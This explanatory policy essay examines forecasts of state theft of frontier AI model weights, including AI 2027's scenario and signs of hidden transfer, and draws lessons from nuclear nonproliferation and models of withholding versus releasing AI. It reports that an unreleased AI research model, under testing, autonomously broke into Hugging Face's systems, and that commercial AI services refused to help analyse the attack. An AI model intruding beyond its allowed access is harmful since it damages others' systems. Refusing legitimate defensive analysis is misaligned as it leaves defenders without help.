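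Meanwhile, China begins merging its AI companies in mid-2026 and plans the theft. Its leaders wait for a better model, expecting only one chance because OpenBrain will notice the theft and improve its security. OpenBrain notices an unusual transfer, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. Even with this help, OpenBrain takes about 12 months to go from security level 3 to level 5.

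The scenario accounts well for the difficulty of using stolen AI technology. Russia's spies routinely steal American AI secrets, but Russia can do little with them because it has no notable AI project of its own. DeepCent has to scramble to get Agent-2 running efficiently.

*AI 2027* also accounts for the help a stolen model could give its new owner's research, which the worked example leaves out. The scenario estimates that stealing the earlier Agent-1 would speed up China's algorithmic research by nearly 50 per cent. It attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms, so China's overall pace would rise by about a quarter, and 12 months of work would take about 9.6 months. The benefit may be smaller in practice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by AI Futures, found that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted.

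The evidence for the theft itself is much weaker than the detail suggests. At a workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 participants (78 per cent) agreed that a state would "most likely" steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. The 78 per cent is the share who agreed, not the probability they gave to a theft. If "most likely" means at least 50 per cent, each of the 21 expected a yearly chance of theft of at least 13 per cent, and 13 per cent is within the 5 to 20 per cent range estimated earlier. But people who attend an AI security workshop probably worry about theft more than most experts do.

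Ten people in another poll put the chance that the US government would find out within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027 at 47 per cent on average. Dean raised this slightly, because the scenario has the government watching AI companies closely, and then assumed that it would find out. By the poll's average, the theft was about as likely to stay hidden for a month as to be discovered. A hidden theft would lead to a very different 2027, with no retaliation or emergency security programme, and the thief could come back for the next model.

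The date is also much less certain than it looks in the story. If the hazard had been 20 per cent a year since April 2025, the chance that the first theft would fall in February 2027 would be about 1 per cent. Neither a theft in that month nor one in 2028 would settle whether Dean's reasoning is right. China also steals Agent-2 in AI Futures' later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, but that scenario borrows the plot of *AI 2027* and should not count as a second estimate.

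### How its first two years compare with events

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Events by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security of weights, end of 2026 | Level 3 | At or just below level 3 |
| China's lag | About 6 months | 2 to 8 months, depending on the measure |
| Other American companies' lag | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months in early 2026 |
| China's AI companies | Start merging in mid-2026 | Still separate |
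| AI that finds software flaws at scale | Early 2027 | April 2026 |
| US government involvement | Deepens in early 2027 | Vetting of new models by June 2026 |
| Theft of a frontier model's weights | February 2027 | None confirmed |

Dean's security forecast has held up well so far. It put OpenBrain at 3.3 by now on Dean's finer scale, which looks only slightly too high compared with the disputed reviews Faisal describes. Dean also expected companies to need government pressure to reach level 5, and 17 of the 27 workshop participants agreed. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, similarly told the *Financial Times* that the laboratories could do much more on security and should be required to.

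The leading American companies' models are much closer in capability than the scenario assumed. This makes theft more likely to succeed, because a thief who can't get into the best-defended company can steal a nearly equal model from another.

AI Futures found in February 2026 that measurable AI progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted, though it did not grade the predicted security levels. At that pace, the theft would happen 34 months after the scenario's publication instead of 22, in February 2028.

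But hacking ability arrived early. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project that follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, notes that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before Agent-2 was due to have similar skills. Delaying every predicted date by a year would therefore put the hacking threat too late.

The tracker lists 27 of the 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track by April 2026. That is 51 per cent of the total, but 87 per cent of the 31 with a clear verdict, which excludes 13 rated "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. It also reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can fully automate coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the *AI 2027* team's timelines slightly again. Outside forecasters at FutureSearch, who had found the scenario far-fetched, wrote a year later that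 many of its predictions "seem scarily close" to reality.

AI 2027's clearest miss so far is its prediction that China's AI companies would merge. In early 2026, traders on Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave a 9 per cent chance that China would nationalise AI research, though the market was small. In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* still said that any of several laboratories could produce the first Chinese model to match Mythos Preview.

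This error affects what China could do with a stolen model. In the scenario, almost half of China's AI computing power is working for one group by mid-2026. With separate companies, the state would have to choose who gets the weights or share them among rivals, and each company that got them would have fewer chips to use them with. China as a whole may also have less computing power than the scenario assumed. In the scenario, it has about 12 per cent of the world's supply by mid-2026, but Epoch AI's figures imply about 8 per cent at the end of 2025.

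Separate companies could also spread a capability further. In one of ChinaTalk's hypothetical scenarios, Z.ai posts the weights of a model as good as Mythos Preview within hours of announcing it. Anyone with enough chips could then run it, so a forecast that counted only China as a recipient would leave out everyone else who could use the model.

The US government got involved earlier than the scenario predicted, and without a known theft to prompt it. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI restricted a new model at the administration's request, and that on the same day Anthropic received approval for a limited release of its strongest cyber model. Constantin's *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (2026) reports that by December the National Security Agency was overseeing unreleased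 models in what Axios called "a secret regulatory regime". This oversight does not necessarily make the weights harder to steal, but officials who follow unreleased models closely may recognise a stolen one sooner, which supports Dean's decision to raise the chance of detection.

The spies described in the scenario remain unproven. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, is 90 per cent sure that OpenAI and Anthropic both have Chinese spies. This is one person's guess, so it should hardly change a forecast that already assumed spies were likely.

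### How such forecasts go wrong

*AI 2027* and the worked example illustrate several mistakes that are easy to make when combining routes:

- Treating a chain of plausible steps as likely. Dean's ten experts gave a 47 per cent chance that the government would discover a theft within a month, and a 33 per cent chance that it would then raise security to level 5 within six months. The chance of both is only about 15 per cent.
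- Moving every date together. If AI progress is slower than expected but hacking skills arrive early, the forecaster should adjust the two separately.
- Leaving out a route. Dean estimates the theft of weights and secrets but not distillation. This matters little for Agent-2, which OpenBrain never releases to customers before the theft, but a good deal for any model on sale.
- Stopping at the first theft. At a steady 20 per cent a year, about 30 per cent of three-year periods with a theft would have more than one. Better security after the first theft would lower this figure, but only if the victim noticed.
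- Using a rate for one thief as the rate for all thieves, or the reverse.
- Grading a forecast on the steps that have come due. *AI 2027* was roughly right about security levels in 2026, but this says little about whether a state will attempt a theft in 2027.

### Signs of a hidden transfer

A state that steals a model will probably keep the theft secret, so forecasters have to look for indirect evidence. How much that evidence should change the forecast depends on how much more likely it is to appear after a theft than without one.

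| Sign | Other possible explanations | How far to update |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's model responds to a secret passphrase that the leader built into its own | Few, if the passphrase stayed secret | A lot |
| A rival matches an unusual skill before outsiders can use the leader's model | Independent discovery, or a stolen insight instead of weights | Considerably |
| A rival runs a much better model with no sign of a training run large enough to produce it | Hidden or rented chips, or a better training method | Moderately |
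| A rival avoids approaches that the leader tried and abandoned | Published research, or staff hired from the leader | Slightly, and more towards stolen insights |
| A rival suddenly stops publishing and isolates its researchers | Fear of sabotage, or commercial secrecy | Slightly |
| The leader abruptly restricts its data centres' connections | Routine precautions, or a failed attack | Slightly |

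Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10 per cent chance that a rival has stolen a model. A sign that is three times as likely if the theft happened as if it didn't raises this to 25 per cent, and one that is 20 times as likely raises it to 69 per cent. Two independent signs of the weaker kind would raise it to 50 per cent. But signs often share an explanation. A company worried about sabotage might stop publishing and isolate its staff in the same month, so those two signs together should raise the estimate little more than one of them would.

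Timing helps distinguish theft from distillation. Distillation from the leader's model could explain a skill that a rival gains four months after the model goes on sale, but not one the rival gains while the model is still inside the leader's laboratory. Forecasters should therefore record when outsiders, including customers in a limited release, first had access to a model.

Signs of better security are easy to misread as evidence that a laboratory has lost secrets. American laboratories have been hiring former intelligence staff, as Constantin reported in November, but the head of the intelligence company Strider says states now target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. A laboratory could respond to that threat without having lost anything. A sudden change at one laboratory, with no public explanation, is stronger evidence of a loss than a gradual change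 across the industry.

Forecasters also need to change the baseline when physical evidence contradicts it, as American analysts failed to do with the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld. Similar evidence today might be a state with few known chips suddenly running a frontier model for thousands of officials.

The absence of visible signs is usually weak evidence that no theft has occurred. If half of thefts would produce a clear sign within a year, a year without one lowers an estimated 10 per cent chance of theft to about 5 per cent. If only one in ten would, the estimate falls only to about 9 per cent. One in ten is more realistic for a thief that uses the stolen model only to improve its own, because its products would then seem to get better through ordinary research.

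## Testing the assumptions behind AI nonproliferation policy

Governments that restrict chips, model weights or access to AI services usually assume that this will keep the number of holders small for a useful time. This nonproliferation assumption, which often goes unstated, combines four claims:

- Few actors can build frontier AI, so few will hold it.
- The leader can keep its lead long enough for the lead to be useful.
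- Governments can identify the holders.
- Controls on chips, models and access reinforce one another.

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of forecasts about who will acquire a dangerous technology. Most forecasters expected far more nuclear states than the nine that exist today.

### Sixty years of nuclear forecasts

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970, up from 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). A month earlier, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told him that at least eight more countries might get the bomb within a decade. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveys these and many other forecasts. The outcomes below include Israel, which has never admitted having nuclear weapons, and count India from its 1974 test.

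| Forecast | What it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 more countries able to make a few bombs within five years | 2 of them had tested one by 1965 |
| McNamara, 1963 | At least 8 new nuclear powers within a decade | 2 of the 8 countries named by 1973, and 2 more later |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 10 nuclear powers by 1970, 15 or 20 by 1975 | 6 in 1970, 7 in 1975 |
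| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | Up to 32 by 1995 | 8 in 1995 |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 more countries with the potential and the incentive | 2 of the 10 built weapons |

McNamara and the CIA named 17 countries between them, and five built nuclear weapons: China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. A forecast based only on technical ability would have been wrong about the other 12. North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006, was on neither list.

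Kennedy's forecast is a less clear failure than it looks. He described what might happen if efforts to ban nuclear tests failed, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that August. A warning can prove wrong because governments act on it, so the table can't show how good the forecasters' judgement was.

Forecasters also underestimated some determined states. In 1957 American intelligence thought China would need more than a decade even to start a weapons programme. China tested a bomb in 1964, using enriched uranium that the CIA had not expected it to have before 1966. The CIA had also expected the Soviet Union to take longer than it did. The record therefore gives reason to doubt that every capable actor will get a dangerous technology, but also to expect that an actor who badly wants it may get it sooner than forecast.

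### Why so few states built the bomb

In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that every country able to make atomic weapons had so far made them. Canada was already a counterexample. Beaton and a co-author later judged that it had been able to build a bomb since 1957. Yusuf concludes that early forecasters paid too much attention to technology and too little to intent. Many capable countries had little reason to want their own bomb because the United States had promised to defend them.

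The political scientist Jacques Hymans went further and argued that supply controls were losing their value because nuclear technology had already spread widely. He thought proliferation depended on whether a country had the rare kind of nationalist leader who wanted the bomb. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, objects that Hymans relied on an inflated count of 48 capable states in 1992. The count assumed that any country could buy uranium and treated three years of running a research reactor as proof of nuclear expertise. It also left out North Korea, which had already removed fuel containing plutonium from its reactor. A later data set ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001.

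Sagan's criticism implies that some of the restraint Hymans saw was a lack of fissile material. Kemp found that most states could build a basic centrifuge, which suggests that lack of interest was more important than inability. How much each contributed remains uncertain.

Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* emphasises that the recipient of a technology still has to get it working and fit it into a larger programme, while other governments try to stop it. Montgomery even argues that A.Q. Khan's network slowed proliferation on balance. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed simpler designs themselves took an average of two. The trade in parts also exposed Khan's customers. Montgomery's argument fits Libya well. But Iran and North Korea ended up with thousands of centrifuges,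 which makes it hard to call the network a success for nonproliferation.

Experts also disagree about how much policy has done to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. CNAS (2026) calls nonproliferation efforts relatively successful. Pelopidas (2011) argues in *The Oracles of Proliferation* that proliferation experts maintain a biased reading of nuclear history, which limits the policies that governments consider.

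Governments are much less likely to forgo advanced AI than nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb is expensive, and no state has used one in war since 1945. A frontier model can write software and earn money, so companies and some criminals want one too. A country may decide not to train a frontier model because of the cost, but it would still have many reasons to run one.

The closest AI counterpart to a security guarantee is reliable access to someone else's model. A country that can rent or download a good model has less reason to build or steal one. Woodward and Rogoyski give satellite navigation as a warning. The United States kept the power to deny GPS to others, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. After the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, France's president warned that European governments could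 not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Restricting access can therefore increase demand for independent systems, even among allies.

### Few builders can still mean many holders

Only a handful of states and companies can train a frontier model, but anyone with enough chips can run a copy. A uranium plant must produce new material for every bomb, but a developer that posts its weights online supplies everyone able to run them. Commey points out that American chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. China cannot use its own rules to recall copies that people abroad have downloaded.

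The claim that few will hold frontier AI is therefore true mainly of the newest closed models, as long as nobody steals them. It stops being true of a given capability once an open-weight model matches it, which currently takes months. The number of builders still helps forecast who will develop new capabilities first, but not how many people will be able to use last year's best ones.

### How long a lead has to last

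A leader can stay ahead for years by continually developing new capabilities, even though each one spreads within months. That may be enough for a government that wants its own forces or companies to have the best system, but it does not keep a particular dangerous skill, such as finding software flaws, away from criminals. Limiting the harm from criminals depends on whether defenders can prepare before the skill spreads.

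Commey's model gives a way to estimate this. Suppose a laboratory gives selected defenders a model some time before it releases the weights to everyone. The chance that a typical defender has protection in place before attackers get a substitute, and before the public release, is:

*μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Here *μ* is the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, *λ* is the rate at which attackers get a substitute and *τ* is the head start in years. The table uses Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 for well-resourced attackers.

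| Head start | Defenders who need 5 months on average | Defenders who need 2 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 7 months | 63 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 12 months | 70 per cent | 26 per cent |
| No public release | 72 per cent | 34 per cent |

A government protects slow defenders much more by helping them prepare faster than by giving them more time. With a seven-month head start, a hospital that needs two years to update its systems has a 20 per cent chance of being ready in time. Withholding the model for ever raises that chance only to 34 per cent, while cutting the hospital's preparation time to five months raises it to 63 per cent.

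### Builders are easier to identify than holders

Nuclear programmes need large plants, and even these can be hard to find. Montgomery notes that the heat from a building full of centrifuges probably helped analysts discover a secret North Korean enrichment site. Training a frontier model also takes a large facility, with tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so governments have a fair chance of knowing who can do it. But a stolen copy running on 16 chips looks like any other job in a data centre, and once a developer has released weights openly, nobody can list everyone who has them.

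An attack may not reveal which model was behind it either. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Its staff used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the agent's actions. OpenAI then disclosed that the intrusion had come from its own tests, and later traced it mainly to an unreleased research model. Someone who had stolen a model would have no reason to disclose its role in an attack.

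This weakens any policy that relies on punishing new holders, including threats to retaliate for theft. Governments can still watch the companies and states able to train frontier models, but they should not take a short list of known holders as evidence that few exist.

### Whether controls reinforce one another

Chip controls and laboratory security reinforce each other because a recipient needs both chips and a model. Chip controls make stolen weights less useful, since a thief with few chips can run only a few copies. Better security at laboratories protects the advantage that chip controls create.

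Blocking one route achieves less when a follower can switch to another. In the earlier example from Commey's model, blocking the illicit routes cut the attackers' rate from 0.95 to 0.75 a year and lengthened their average wait from 13 months to 16. If the attackers made up half the loss by putting more effort into their remaining routes, the rate would fall only to 0.85 and the wait would be 14 months. Commey's published model doesn't include this kind of response, so it may overstate how much a new control achieves.

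American policies have sometimes worked against each other. In January 2026 the government made it easier for approved customers in China to buy H200-class chips, and in June its letter to Anthropic cut off businesses in allied countries from two American models. The government has also promoted open-weight models, which helps defenders at home but gives foreign rivals models to copy. Customers who lose access to an American model can switch to a Chinese one, so restricting access may help the companies that chip controls are meant to hold back.

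### What the withholding model finds

Commey's model compares four ways to handle an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can keep the system under controlled access, give it to selected defenders before a public release, release its weights with safeguards, or release them with minimal restrictions. Commey's model includes well-resourced attackers, opportunists who would misuse whatever is easily available, and defenders spread across many organisations.

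The calculation rests on four simplifications:

- The laboratory sticks to its announced policy.
- Each actor has a constant, independent chance of getting a substitute.
- An actor either has the capability in full or lacks it.
- A single score adds up benefits and harms over time, counts later ones for less, and subtracts a one-off cost because nobody can recall released weights.

At Commey's baseline rates, 61 per cent of well-resourced attackers would have a substitute after a year of restriction, compared with 50 per cent of defenders. Immediate release would therefore give new capability to the other 39 per cent of these attackers, the other 50 per cent of defenders, and nearly all the opportunists, who have few other ways to get it. Whether release does more good than harm depends heavily on how much damage the opportunists would do.

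Commey then calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations of inputs.

| Policy | Baseline score (higher is better) | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.07 | 31 per cent |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 44 per cent |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18 per cent |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7 per cent |

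The shares depend on the range of inputs that Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With a wider range, controlled access is best in 32 per cent of combinations and safeguarded release in 33 per cent. The inputs are also illustrative rather than measured.

Whether controlled access is best depends more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on the speed of sophisticated attackers. Controlled access is best in only 2.5 per cent of combinations of assumptions when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38 per cent when it is in the highest. The share falls from 25 per cent when sophisticated attackers are in the slowest quarter of their range to 13 per cent when they are in the fastest. Evidence that state hackers already have a capability is therefore not enough to justify releasing it.

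In the baseline, the best head start for defenders is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed. A laboratory could rarely keep a promise of that much lead time, because open-weight developers have recently caught up in two to eight months.

### Current policies

Chip export controls have the strongest case among current policies because they restrict something that followers can't copy. They make it harder to train a frontier model and to run one at scale. Smuggling reduces their effect, and they do little against a small group that needs to run only one copy of a model.

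Halving the benefit that followers get from distillation would eventually add only one to two and a half months to their lag, so measures against distillation are worthwhile mainly if they are cheap.

China has proposed controls of its own. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a draft of 16 October covers 23 AI technologies. Companies would need permission to deploy models containing restricted technology abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology behind large models trained on sensitive national data and behind agents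 that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

The draft is almost the reverse of the American letter of June, which restricted the use of models running on the developer's own servers. China would not restrict that use and would instead control the transfer of the technology. This fits the problem better because a government can later cut off access to a service but can't take back a copy that has already been transferred.

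The draft does not yet amount to a ban on open weights. Exporters had to start registering some transfers immediately, and *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times column, argues that Beijing is showing that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so. In August, Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) noted that Xi Jinping had called for both openness and control in one speech, and judged that China had not decided how to balance them.

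Forecasters should therefore include some chance that China stops releasing its best weights. Models already online, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, would remain available, but users outside China would get no better open-weight model until a developer elsewhere released one.

A laboratory that withholds its weights achieves little if a rival releases a similar model. It can still prevent misuse until that release, and it avoids making an irreversible decision early. Withholding helps most when no other developer is close to the same capability.

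A laboratory can also slow its own training, for example to improve its security first. Suppose a six-week delay cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20 to 10 per cent. If the other inputs match the earlier worked example, a rival's chance of getting the model early falls from 12 to 6 per cent, but its average lag grows by only about 0.4 months. The delay could shorten the laboratory's lead by up to 1.5 months. The loss would be smaller against a rival that relies on distillation, because that rival would also have to wait for the new model. Slowing down for security is therefore a poor way to protect an average lead, but it may be worthwhile if the aim is to reduce the risk of a disastrous early theft.

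### Delay, burden and preparation

Supporters of controls can argue that delay is enough, as General Groves believed about the bomb. Sagan's work suggests that a shortage of fissile material held many countries back. A few extra months could let software companies fix flaws found using a new model. The argument fails if nobody uses the time, or if followers find another route so quickly that the controls don't delay them.

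Critics can reply that controls mostly burden people who obey them. The June letter cut off Anthropic's lawful customers but would not have stopped a thief. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, commercial AI services refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards treated the evidence as dangerous material. Hugging Face completed the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed because people could copy and publish the software freely.

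The comparison with encryption is weaker for frontier AI, because encryption never needed thousands of scarce chips. Controls also stop many opportunists, even if they barely affect a foreign intelligence service. But they do burden defenders, and governments could reduce that burden by arranging emergency access for hospitals, infrastructure operators and others responding to an attack.

Preparing for many actors to have advanced AI helps however they obtain it, including through lawful open release. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-run attacks have so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and outdated software. Defenders can also use AI. In July 2025 a Google agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for developers to fix it before attackers could use it. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that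 sends AI-discovered flaws to the organisations that need to fix them, but it published no figures on how quickly those organisations do so. Poorly funded organisations with old systems will struggle to keep up, and some harms have no fix comparable to a software update.

Better evidence on illicit transfer would change how much weight each approach deserves.

| Finding | Approach it would favour |
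|---|---|
| Followers lose ground over a year or more after losing smuggled chips or models to distil | Controls as delay |
| Investigators find few thefts, and the thieves could not run what they took | Controls as delay |
| Smugglers and distillers replace blocked supplies within weeks | Fewer controls on lawful users |
| Attackers already use stolen models as good as those that defenders cannot get | Wider access for defenders |
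| Stolen weights reach several buyers or appear online | Preparing for many holders |
| A theft comes to light years after it happened | Preparing for many holders |

Governments will probably have to choose before most of this evidence arrives. Preparation is the safest place to start, because faster defences also make any delay more useful, and defenders who are not ready gain little from a delay.
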